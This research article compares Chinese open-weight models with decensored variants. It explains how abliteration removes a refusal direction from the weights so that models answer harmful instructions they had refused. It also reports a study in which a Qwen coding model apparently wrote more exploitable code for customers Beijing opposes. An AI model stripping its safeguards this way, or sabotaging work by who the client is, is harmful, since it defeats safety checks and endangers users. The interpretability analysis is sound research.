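# Decensored versions of Chinese open-weight models compared with their originals

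## What the models censor and what a comparison of two versions can show

Several Chinese companies release open-weight language models, meaning that anyone can download a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), run it on their own machines and alter it. The best known are Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Moonshot AI's Kimi. Many of these models refuse questions about Chinese politics or answer them with the Chinese government's account. Outsiders have published altered copies that censor less, known as decensored variants. Some, such as R1-1776 from the American search company Perplexity, were made by further training. Others were made by "abliteration", which edits the weights directly to try to remove the model's tendency to refuse. The original usually stays available for download, so researchers can compare the two versions and look for what changed inside the model.

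The original models are widely used. Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads by August 2026, according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*. The article also cites figures from the developer platform OpenRouter showing that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of usage in late 2024 to more than 45% in June 2026. Airbnb's customer service chatbot and Uber Eats' search functions are both built on Qwen. A company that builds on a model also inherits any political behavior trained into it.

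### Weights, activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far. The software then picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process. The model's weights are the billions of numbers, arranged in matrices, that determine how it computes these probabilities.

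Developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the weights over a very large body of text so that the model predicts the next token better. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not yet learned to act as an assistant. Post-training teaches it to do so through example answers and rewards for answers that human raters prefer. Developers can also use this stage to teach the model what to decline. Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it is not the removable filter over a neutral core that people often picture. If so, the censorship probably can't be removed cleanly.

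A model processes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, it represents the token as a list of numbers, often thousands long, called the activation. Each layer uses its own weight matrices to compute an updated activation and passes it to the next layer. The weights stay the same from one question to the next, while the activations change with every input.

Researchers often look for a direction in the space of activations along which some property varies. The simplest method subtracts one average activation from another. For example, if activations had only three numbers, the average at some layer might be (4, 1, 2) over a hundred refused questions and (1, 1, −2) over a hundred answered ones. The difference is (3, 0, 4), which has length 5, so dividing it by 5 gives the direction as a vector of length one, (0.6, 0, 0.8). Researchers can then score a new question by multiplying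 each entry of its activation by the matching entry of the direction and adding the results. An activation of (2, 5, 1) scores 0.6×2 + 0×5 + 0.8×1 = 2. The refused average scores 4 and the answered average −1, so the new question lies a little closer to the refused ones.

A direction like this may correlate with refusal without causing it. If every refused question was about China and no answered one was, the direction could represent the subject rather than refusal. Steering is a better test, in which the researcher adds or subtracts the direction while the model runs. If adding it produces refusals and subtracting it removes them, the direction plays some causal role in refusal.

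### The rules, and the two places where censorship sits

On 15 August 2023, China began to apply a set of rules for chatbots and similar services, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. In the translation Sidley published in 2023, Article 4 requires providers to adhere to "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, providers whose services can sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launch. According to CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, 611 services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025.

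The Measures govern services offered to the public in China and exempt developers who offer no such service. A file of weights on a foreign download site is not clearly a service, which raises the question of why the weights themselves are censored.

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, requires tests of the model's raw output, before any other software has processed it. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in one test bank. It may refuse at most 5% of those in a second bank, which covers China's political system, image, ethnic groups and history. At least 90% of its sampled output must also be free of listed risks, which include harm to the national image. A model would therefore fail if it refused every question about China. It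 would do well if it answered the second bank with the government's account, though the standard doesn't prescribe this.

The standard came out after many of the models at issue, including DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, but a draft dates from May 2024. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud are listed as drafting organisations. The standard's American translators doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts.

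The same standard separately requires providers to screen what users type, with keyword lists, classifiers or other means. Such a filter is software separate from the model, so it can produce censorship that the weights do not contain. The open versions of the models come without these filters. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, observed filters operating in March 2025. They put 80 sensitive questions to five Chinese chat services, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese (240 in all), and recorded the traffic between server and browser. When they asked Qwen "Who is the leader of China?", its server sent a complete and correct answer naming Xi Jinping, but the browser then showed a content warning in its place. Filters differ greatly between companies: Baidu's service blocked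 186 of the 240 questions at least once, while ByteDance's Doubao blocked only 14.

DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes both layers, the safety behaviour of the model and an external risk control system in the official service. Users could see the external system operate. Fortune (2025) described the app writing paragraphs on human rights violations in Xinjiang and then abruptly replacing them with a stock message.

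Some of the censorship is still there when a model is downloaded. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that R1 censors even when it runs locally with no filter around it. The paper presents this as the first case of its kind, which seems too strong. In early 2024, Yu's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* had already found that an earlier DeepSeek model gave pro-government answers both on the company's site and on Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models.

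Researchers who use a model through the developer's API cannot always tell whether censorship comes from the model's weights or from the developer's service. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) tested R1 on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored elsewhere. Twelve produced an error message or a blank response. For another 72, the model's written-out reasoning mentioned the topic, but the final answer contained none of the topic's key terms. The weights may have caused the omission, or DeepSeek may have intervened between the reasoning and the answer; its documentation does not make clear which. Running a downloaded copy removes this doubt because the output does not pass through DeepSeek's service.

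### Refusal, deflection and state narrative

Censored answers take different forms, and the simplest is refusal. Naseh and colleagues report that a local copy of R1, given the prompt "Discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square", apologised and replied that it could not answer.

A model deflects when it changes the subject or gives a stock phrase without openly declining to answer. CBS News asked Qwen a factual question about Winnie the Pooh, whom Chinese dissidents use as a stand-in for Xi. Qwen warned the reporter to use respectful language and suggested other questions about China's development.

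A state narrative is a full answer that presents the government's account as fact. When Naseh and colleagues asked R1 about the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement, it called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory since ancient times" and looked forward to complete reunification. This form of censorship is the hardest to notice for readers who don't know the subject, because nothing in the answer shows that anything is missing.

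Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,030 English prompts that set off censorship in R1. The model answered 97.3% of them with a formulaic positive statement about China and explicitly refused the other 2.7%. The researchers' scheme has no category for deflection, so these figures don't show how often R1 deflects. They had first discarded every prompt that any of three American models flagged as unsafe. This filter matters because an existing set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics was full of requests that are harmful in any country, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused around 83% of the prompts.

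The mix of refusals, slanted answers and factual answers varies by subject. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small Qwen model, eight questions per subject and used other language models to classify the answers. The model refused all eight questions on Tiananmen Square. It refused none on Tibet, where the judges rated half its answers factual and half "steered", their label for answers with a slanted framing. The exact shares mean little with so few questions, but the difference between subjects is large.

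Censorship also changes between generations of a model. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) scored how far answers on Chinese politics lean towards the official line, on a scale where comparable Western topics score about 1. Two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 scored 5.00, the maximum, but refused none of the questions, so a test that counts only refusals would classify them as uncensored.

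### A baseline across models

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports the broadest measurement of the originals. Pan and Xu, both political scientists, wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, with subjects taken from events censored on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports and from Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They put the questions to four Chinese models and five American ones, in most cases in 100 separate conversations per model, and shuffled the order each time.

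When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models ranged from 0% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to 2.8% for a version of Meta's Llama 2 labelled "uncensored". Pan and Xu also counted answers that were completely inaccurate, meaning that they left out the key facts of a correct answer. DeepSeek had the highest rate of these, at around 22%, while BaiChuan, which refused the most questions, had about 8%, within the American range of 6% to 10%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

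Government pressure may cause this censorship, but Chinese training text might also contain less about these events after decades of online censorship. If missing text were the only cause, a model should censor heavily in Chinese and little in English. Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese, but the gap between languages within a model was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. However, the US standards agency NIST found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese and relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

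A second check used 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as Xi Jinping's biography or the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, about which information circulates freely in China. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these, which is evidence against a general lack of ability as the explanation for their refusals. Pan and Xu report that democratic movements drew the most refusals, followed by ethnic issues, while Chinese leaders and policies drew very few. ChatGLM, the mildest of the four, was the only one to predate the Interim Measures, but it also has academic origins, and a single model is weak evidence. Pan and Xu state that their study is observational and does not establish that regulation caused the censorship.

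Their measures also have limits. They detect refusals by looking for certain phrases in short answers, including "I do not know", so an honest admission of ignorance counts as a refusal. The Liu Xiaobo answer could be a falsehood the model was deliberately trained to give, or one it made up because it had little information about him. An answer that gives the key facts but adopts the government's framing counts as accurate, so the rates probably understate how often the models repeat state narratives.

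Western and Russian models also withhold political information. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures and found refusals or omissions in all three groups, mostly tailored to the provider's home audience.

### Original and variant as a natural experiment

DeepSeek and GPT-4o differ in training text, size, developer and governing law, any of which could explain a difference in their answers. An original model and its decensored variant are alike in nearly all these respects. They have the same architecture and pretraining, and the only intended difference is that the variant has been modified to remove censorship.

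Decensored models and their originals are good subjects for model diffing, which compares two models' internals to find out how their behaviour differs. The most direct method is to subtract the original's weights from the variant's, matrix by matrix, giving ΔW = W(variant) − W(original). If ΔW is zero, the alteration did not change that matrix. The subtraction is meaningful only because the variant descends from the original. If two models have the same shape but began training from different random numbers, the entries in row 10 and column 20 of corresponding matrices have unrelated functions.

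Researchers can also give both versions the same question and compare their activations layer by layer, either directly or with tools such as crosscoders, which learn one dictionary of features for both models. Comparing activations may point to different layers than comparing weights, because a layer with unchanged weights will still show different activations if its input from an earlier layer has changed.

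In a natural experiment, events outside the researchers' control change one factor for some cases and leave similar cases as they were. Decensored variants fit this description fairly well. They also suit the test that Lin proposes for claims about fine-tuning, which is to see what changes when someone applies or removes fine-tuning while the external filters stay fixed. When both versions are run from downloaded weights, the developer's filters are absent from both.

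A better controlled experiment would post-train one base model twice on identical material, except that only one run would include the politically censored examples. It would then repeat both runs to measure how much the results vary by chance. Outsiders cannot do this for Qwen or DeepSeek because they do not have the developers' post-training data. They have to work with changes that somebody else made for practical reasons, and those changes can affect more than censorship. Retraining on new answers can alter tone, length and opinions on unrelated matters. An edit meant to reduce refusals in general can also make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Comparing several variants of one original helps, because a change that different methods have in common is more likely to concern the censorship itself.

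ΔW shows the changes an outsider made to suppress the censorship, while any changes the developer made to install it are in the difference between the base model and the original. The first set of changes need not reverse the second, because new training could override the censorship and leave the mechanism behind it in place.

The main question is whether decensoring changes the model's viewpoint or only stops it refusing. A model that originally refused to discuss June 1989 might, once altered, describe soldiers killing protesters, or it might say that the government restored stability. Counting refusals would score both answers as the same success. The second outcome is possible, since Qwen3.5 combines no refusals with the maximum slant. For some questions, there is no refusal to remove. When CBS News asked Qwen about forced labour camps for Uyghurs, it immediately answered that there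 are none, and an edit that affected only refusals would not change that answer. If a retrained variant answers differently, the new view may have been in the weights all along, or it may have come from the outsiders' training examples.

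## Variants made by further training

To tell where a retrained variant's new answers come from, researchers need to know what its training examples contained and who wrote them. Makers of retrained variants typically list sensitive topics, collect questions about them and obtain answers they consider factual, often from another model, called the teacher. They then train the original model on these answers and check that it can still do mathematics, write code and handle other ordinary tasks.

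### What a model learns from an example

The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer gives the model a question together with the desired answer. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each token in that answer. Formally, it minimises the loss

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the question, yₜ is the t-th token of the answer and T is the number of tokens in it. With natural logarithms, a token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one at 0.02 adds about 3.9. The tokens that the model considered least likely therefore tend to change the weights most. If a model is about to apologise when someone asks about June 1989, the opening words of a factual answer will be among those tokens.

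The training loss weights every token equally, whether the token is part of a factual claim or a stock opening phrase. A variant can therefore pick up the teacher model's style as well as its account of events.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out their reasoning before they answer, so each training example should include a chain of reasoning that leads to the uncensored answer. Training on answers alone could weaken the model's tendency to reason first.

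### R1-1776

Perplexity released R1-1776 on 18 February 2025, according to TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release*. DeepSeek had released the original model, R1, a month earlier. Both models have 671 billion parameters. The "1776" in the variant's name refers to the year of the American Declaration of Independence.

Human experts identified around 300 topics that China censors, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Perplexity then built a multilingual classifier to detect text about these topics and used it to find 40,000 sensitive prompts. The prompts came from users, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1*, and TestingCatalog reports that Perplexity took care to obtain their consent. Perplexity paired the prompts with answers and trained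 R1 on the pairs with NeMo 2.0, Nvidia's software for training models.

eWeek reported one before-and-after example, a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1 repeated China's claim to Taiwan and made no financial prediction. R1-1776 gave a detailed financial analysis, which included the risk that China would retaliate with export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks. R1 could presumably have written a similar analysis about a less sensitive country. In this case, the training probably redirected an ability that the model already had and did not need to supply new facts.

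To test *R1 1776*, Perplexity assembled more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and other language models judged how likely the variant was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. In the model card, the description published alongside the weights, Perplexity also reports that the variant performed on par with R1 on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. The company describes the model as unbiased, accurate and factual, but the test it describes covers only evasion and sanitising, so a direct answer that was wrong or one-sided could have passed.

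Perplexity does not identify in the model card who or what wrote the training answers and the accompanying reasoning. Nor does it list the topics, publish the examples or give the training settings. This is a serious gap for anyone comparing R1 with R1-1776 as an experiment. If a Western model wrote the answers, R1-1776 may have acquired that model's opinions and style. If R1 wrote them under a different prompt, the new answers would be much better evidence of what R1 already knew.

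The retraining seems to have affected more than political answers. Microsoft later tested R1-1776 against its own variant and reported a significant drop in R1-1776's score on a set of school mathematics problems in Chinese. Microsoft had an interest in making its own variant look better, but the result is compatible with Perplexity's claim if Perplexity did not use this benchmark. Researchers often study censorship by putting Chinese questions to both R1-1776 and the original. If R1-1776 handles Chinese text differently in general, some of the differences they find will have nothing to do with censorship.

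### Retraining R1 on its own answers

Microsoft's variant, MAI-DS-R1, followed in April 2025. According to its model card, the company trained it on about 350,000 multilingual examples covering topics on which R1 had shown bias. Microsoft added 110,000 examples from Tulu 3, a public training set, about safety and refusing harmful requests. It states on its Azure platform that it generated the reasoning and final answers by running both sets of questions through R1 itself. Because the answers came from R1, the variant should not have picked up another model's style.

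This also suggests that R1 could write acceptable answers on censored topics under some conditions. Microsoft does not explain in the card how it obtained them. It may have sampled many answers to each question and kept the uncensored ones, in which case the facts came from R1, or it may have supplied the facts in the prompt and asked R1 to write them up. Microsoft says its purpose was to fill "information gaps" in R1, which fits the second possibility slightly better, but the phrase is too vague to be conclusive.

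Microsoft tested MAI-DS-R1 on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, all on topics that R1 blocked. It reports that the model unblocked 99.3% of them, the same as Perplexity's R1-1776 (the model card has "blocked", evidently a slip). Microsoft also scored how well each answer addressed the question, on a scale from 0 to 4, and MAI-DS-R1 did better than R1-1776. Neither measure checks whether the answers are true, and Perplexity's test doesn't either.

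The safety examples make this pair harder to interpret. Microsoft trained the model to refuse less often on Chinese politics and more often on topics such as weapons and cybercrime. On 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, MAI-DS-R1 produced less harmful content than either R1 or R1-1776. If a researcher finds a change in some part of the network involved in refusal, either kind of training could have caused it.

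### Rewarding a point of view

Eric Hartford, the chief scientist of Lazarus AI, used a more elaborate training method for ReAligned-Qwen3.5 (2026). Qwen3.5 models tend to slant their answers on Chinese politics rather than refuse, so retraining them mostly means changing the content of those answers.

Hartford writes in the model card for Lazarus AI's *ReAligned-Qwen3.5-2B* that he generated prompts from a large list of sensitive topics and ran them through the original model. A classifier scored the answers, and he discarded every prompt that the original answered acceptably. The training therefore concentrated on questions where the model showed bias, which should reduce unnecessary changes elsewhere. Hartford's classifier judged the model's answers, whereas the one used for R1-1776 identified prompts about sensitive subjects.

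After a round of supervised fine-tuning, Hartford applied a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a reward function scores each one. The algorithm then compares each score with the average for the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i. Suppose four answers receive 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.35, so their values of A are about −1.1, −0.8, 0.8 and 1.1. Training makes answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. At this stage, the model learns from its own text rather than a teacher's.

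The reward still contains a point of view. Its main part is the classifier's estimate of whether an answer reflects what Hartford calls "International Institutional Consensus" or the framing of the Chinese state. He uses the first term for answers grounded in historical evidence, international reporting, human rights documentation and academic consensus. Other parts reward coherence and refusing genuinely harmful requests, and penalise formulaic writing. Hartford warns that the model may overcorrect towards Western institutional framing, and that the same method could push a model towards other ideologies.

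According to the card, the share of biased answers fell from 84.2% to 4.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.4% on the same benchmark and ChatGPT-4o 3.1%. Hartford does not state what judged these answers. If the classifier that supplied the training rewards also judged the answers, the low figure would partly measure how well the model had learned to score well on that classifier. He reports that the classifier is 99.8% accurate, but it may be less accurate on answers from a model trained to score well on it, and he recommends additional human evaluation for this reason. He also says the process preserves the model's general abilities but gives no scores for them.

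For comparisons of weights, the most useful part of the recipe is LoRA, a method that leaves the original matrix W in place and learns a small correction to it. The correction is the product of two narrow matrices, so the altered matrix is W + BA and ΔW = BA. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full retraining can change about 16.8 million numbers independently. With 16 columns in B and 16 rows in A, LoRA trains only 131,072. The result can still alter every entry of W, but only in a limited number of independent ways, which makes the change easier to analyse. (The 16 is an example; Hartford does not give his setting.)

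Hartford recommends using a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to tell the model not to refuse political questions merely because they are sensitive. A fair comparison would give this prompt to both versions or to neither.

### Unlearning, and an effect on code

The Israeli company Hirundo describes its method as "behavioral unlearning" and calls the results "Westernized" models. Its chief executive, Ben Luria, told CBS News that the original Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave censored, propagandistic or politically biased answers to 89.8% of sensitive prompts, compared with 2.8% for the altered version. The test used 500 prompts on 15 topics.

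It is unclear how closely this method resembles ordinary training. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article from the anoni.net community, describes behavioural unlearning as extra training that makes a model forget one behaviour. In a general account of its technology, Hirundo contrasts its approach with fine-tuning and says it combines "Data Influence analysis" with editing vectors and weights. If the method only removed a behaviour and did not train the model on new answers, the modified model's answers would be good evidence of what the original already knew. Hirundo's descriptions are too general to show that it works this way, and Luria says the goal is to realign the model to "Western standards", which is broader than removing censorship.

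Hirundo's work on a second model suggests that political training may affect tasks unrelated to politics. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, October 2026) describes an experiment on Qwen3-Coder, a coding model. The researchers repeatedly asked it for the same web service, where users log in and store a secret. They changed only the phrase in the system prompt that named the customer, then attacked each app with ready-made exploits. They built 190 apps for each named customer and 380 for neutral ones.

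Of the apps written for a US defence contractor, 70% were exploitable, compared with 59% for a Chinese defence contractor. Nearly half of the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group let any user read everyone else's secrets, compared with about a third for neutral customers. When the prompt also asked for secure code, 74% of the US contractor's apps were still exploitable, compared with 59% for neutral customers. Hirundo then repeated the experiment with its altered model, which gave censored or biased answers on 4.0% of the company's political benchmark, down from 46.6% before the alteration. The three gaps were no longer statistically significant.

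One explanation is that the same internal mechanism influences both political answers and code for customers whom Beijing opposes; another is that the alteration made the model less sensitive to the customer's identity in general. The altered model performed about as well as the original on ten other programming tasks, which is evidence against broad damage but is consistent with both explanations. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that the researchers chose the task because it showed the clearest gap of the 11 tasks in a small trial. The altered model still showed one significant gap between the US contractor and a neutral customer. Hirundo sells model repairs, and the article reports that no independent replication had been found by 1 November 2026.

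The company has since applied a small "Westernization adapter" to 17 models that other developers had built on Qwen. These "decision models" judge whether an AI system should allow a request. Leybovich (2026), in *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*, used 496 pairs of matching requests to measure how much more restrictively the models rated requests about China than requests about other places. One of Perplexity's models rated the requests about China 16 points more worthy of restriction on a 100-point scale. The adapter reduced the gap by 46% to 82%, depending on the model. If the bias comes from Qwen, as Leybovich argues, it survived the further training that turned Qwen into a decision model.

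### The choice of teacher

The American lab Nous Research released Arete-27B in November 2026. It made the model by training Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on about 52.8 million tokens, according to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors*. Nous said its aim was "to reinforce Western values". It considers the original model's bias shallow because so little training changed the answers.

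Nous first planned to use Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model from Nvidia, as the teacher, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Китайская ИИ-модель Qwen начала ориентироваться на западные ценности после апгрейда* ("The Chinese AI model Qwen has begun to follow Western values after an upgrade"). Nous found that this American model had itself absorbed too many Chinese values, so it chose Inkling, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab. Nous suspects that Nemotron's bias came from the use of Chinese open-weight models in its training.

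If Nous had kept Nemotron as the teacher, its variant might have answered more questions while still repeating parts of the government's account. A researcher who did not know about the teacher could have concluded that Qwen's viewpoint was hard to change. With Inkling as the teacher, a researcher could make the opposite error and mistake a view that came from Inkling for one that was already present in Qwen.

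A model trained on a teacher's output does not always reproduce the teacher's slant. The San Francisco company CTGT trained a model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash, expecting it to inherit some of the censorship. When researchers asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, a DeepSeek model's answer was that there was no evidence of them. The new model's answer was that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities", according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. CTGT had designed its model around financial calculations, so the teacher's output may have included little about Xinjiang. The result is therefore little reassurance about a variant like Arete, because the examples for a decensored variant are mostly about sensitive subjects, and the variant learns to reproduce the teacher's account of them.

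Nous tested Arete with 803 prompts in seven categories: free speech, ideology, free markets, education, data protection, democracy and the environment. The share of answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 1%, which matched the Western models in the test. Average factual accuracy rose only from 2.32 to 2.98 on a five-point scale, so answers without propaganda could evidently still be incomplete or wrong. The rise might reflect facts learned from Inkling, or facts already stored in Qwen but left out of its answers. The categories show that Nous was concerned with more than censorship, so Arete may differ from Qwen on economic or environmental questions that the Chinese government does not censor.

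The starting figure of 22% is lower than those for other Qwen models largely because of the choice of questions. Another company, Interpretic AI, tested the same original on Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese. A language model judged the original's answers to 98 of the 113 politically sensitive questions (86.7%) to be censored. Interpretic's own variant, made with an undisclosed "targeted weight edit", had 4 censored answers. Each maker found large changes on its own test, but these results can't be used to rank the variants.

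| Variant | Original | Method | Training material | Teacher | Maker's reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1776 | DeepSeek-R1 | Supervised fine-tuning | Answers to 40,000 prompts on about 300 topics | Not named | Reasoning on par with the original |
| MAI-DS-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Further training on examples | About 350,000 topic examples and 110,000 safety examples | DeepSeek-R1 | 99.3% of blocked prompts unblocked |
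| ReAligned-Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.5 | Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO, with LoRA | Prompts that the original answered with bias | Not named; a classifier supplies rewards | Biased answers down from 84.2% to 4.1% |
| Westernized Qwen3.6 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Behavioural unlearning | Unknown | Unknown | Censored or biased answers down from 89.8% to 2.8% |
| Westernized Qwen3-Coder | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | Behavioural unlearning | Unknown | Unknown | Censored or biased answers down from 46.6% to 4.0% |
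| Arete-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Supervised fine-tuning | About 52.8 million tokens | Inkling | Propaganda down from 22% to 1%; accuracy up from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5 |

### Which pairs isolate the censorship best

For research on DeepSeek-R1, the best comparison includes the original, R1-1776 and MAI-DS-R1. Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1 had no outside teacher model but received extra safety training. Perplexity's R1-1776 had no reported safety training, but its teacher model is unknown. A change that appears in both variants is therefore less likely to come from the safety training or the teacher. Few academic groups can easily run these models, because each takes up about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. The Spanish company Multiverse Computing also made a decensored R1, but it compressed the model too, so the differences from the original include whatever the compression discarded.

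ReAligned-Qwen3.5 is much more practical, since the version with 2 billion parameters needs only about 4 gigabytes. Hartford trained it only on questions the original answered badly, and LoRA limits the form of the change, so it is a good subject for finding where retraining acts. It is less useful for showing whether the new viewpoint was already present in Qwen, because Hartford rewarded that viewpoint directly. Arete has a similar problem because it had a named outside teacher and a broader political aim, but researchers can at least compare it with Interpretic's edit of the same original.

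A smaller intervention would leave less room for new opinions and facts, and *Bubba Qwen3.6 27B LoRA 3ep*, a LoRA adapter for a Qwen model, comes close to this. Its maker trained it on only 492 pairs of preferred and rejected answers using ORPO, which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The maker also used the same data to build a steering direction and to edit the weights directly. Steering scored higher on neutrality (3.80 against 3.60) but lower on corroboration (17.60 against 18.00), though the differences are small and the scores come from the maker's own test. Still, three alterations of one original, all derived from the same examples, are close to what a controlled comparison needs.

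With so few examples, a researcher can also read them all and then ask the variant about events they don't mention. If the variant describes such an event accurately and the original would not, the facts must have come from the original's weights. The same test would work for R1-1776 or Arete if their makers published the training examples. Abliteration avoids the problem because it gives the model no new answers to learn.

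## Abliteration and the difference between two sets of weights

Abliteration needs no training examples. A developer measures how a model's activations differ between harmful requests, which the model usually refuses, and harmless ones, which it answers. The developer then alters the weights so that the model can no longer produce this difference. A short formula describes the whole change, so researchers can predict what ΔW should look like and check whether it does.

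### The refusal direction

The method goes back to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, including four of Alibaba's Qwen models and two from another Chinese family, Yi. For each model, they subtracted the average activation over 128 harmless instructions from the average over 128 harmful ones. They did this at every layer and several token positions, then kept the direction that affected refusal most and other behaviour least.

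They tested the direction by steering. When they removed it from the activations throughout the network, the models answered many harmful instructions they had previously refused. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

The direction therefore helps cause refusal, but what it represents is less clear. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent harm or danger rather than refusal. A model might refuse a question about Tiananmen Square without representing the question as dangerous, in which case removing a "danger" direction would do little to prevent the refusal.

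### The edit as arithmetic

Each layer computes an update and adds it to the activation it receives, so the activation is a running total of what all the earlier layers have contributed. The matrices that produce these updates are mainly the last one in the attention block, which moves information between tokens, and the last one in the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Researchers say that these matrices "write" to the activations.

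If such a matrix W receives an input a, it adds Wa to the running total. Abliteration replaces W with

W′ = W − r rᵀW

where r is the refusal direction, written as a column of numbers with length one, and rᵀ is the same numbers written as a row. The product rᵀW gives the amount that each entry of the input contributes along r. Multiplying by r turns these amounts back into a matrix, and the subtraction removes them from W.

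Suppose each activation vector has only two numbers, r is (0.6, 0.8), and the rows of W are (2, 1) and (0, 1). Then rᵀW = (0.6×2 + 0.8×0, 0.6×1 + 0.8×1) = (1.2, 1.4), and the matrices are as follows.

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2, 1 | 0, 1 |
| ΔW = −r rᵀW | −0.72, −0.84 | −0.96, −1.12 |
| W′ = W + ΔW | 1.28, 0.16 | −0.96, −0.12 |

For the input (1, 1), the original matrix outputs (3, 1), whose component along r is 0.6×3 + 0.8×1 = 2.6. The edited matrix outputs (1.44, −1.08), whose component along r is 0.6×1.44 − 0.8×1.08 = 0. This component is zero for every input because rᵀW′ = (0, 0).

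The columns of ΔW are −1.2r and −1.4r. Both are multiples of r, so the matrix has rank one, meaning that its outputs all lie along a single direction. Its size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is √3.4, or about 1.84. That is three quarters of the size of W, but only because the example is so small. The outputs of a matrix with 4,096 rows can span as many as 4,096 independent directions. If r accounted for an average share of such a matrix's squared size, ΔW would be 1/√4,096 of the size of W, or about 1.6%.

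A change this small can leave most abilities intact. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Arditi and colleagues measured 76.5% for the edited Qwen 72B and 77.2% for the original. But accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell consistently after the edit, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which the original model might decline to discuss.

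### An edit without new answers

The maker computes r from the original's activations, and ΔW from r and the original's weights. Neither step uses text about Tiananmen Square, so if an abliterated variant describes soldiers shooting protesters, the information must already have been in the original. The same answer from R1-1776 would be much weaker evidence that its original contained the information, because Perplexity's training examples may have supplied it.

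In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026), Ju-Chun Ko, a Taiwanese legislator who also teaches at National Taiwan University, compared Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with an abliterated copy. Ko asked both versions three open questions about 1989, three times each in Traditional Chinese, Simplified Chinese and English. The original refused in 23 of its 27 answers, and none of the other four said that the army had fired on civilians. Ko also asked both versions to judge statements as true or false. In Traditional Chinese, the original agreed 57% of the time that the army fired on civilians and 58% of the time that it did not. The abliterated copy agreed with the true statement 63 percentage points more often than with its denial.

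The edit could not have taught the model these facts about 1989. The copy stores some of its weights more precisely than the original file, which might have improved its answers slightly, but greater precision doesn't add facts. Its answers still affirmed Beijing's position on Taiwan, so the edit had not simply revealed a Western account of Chinese politics.

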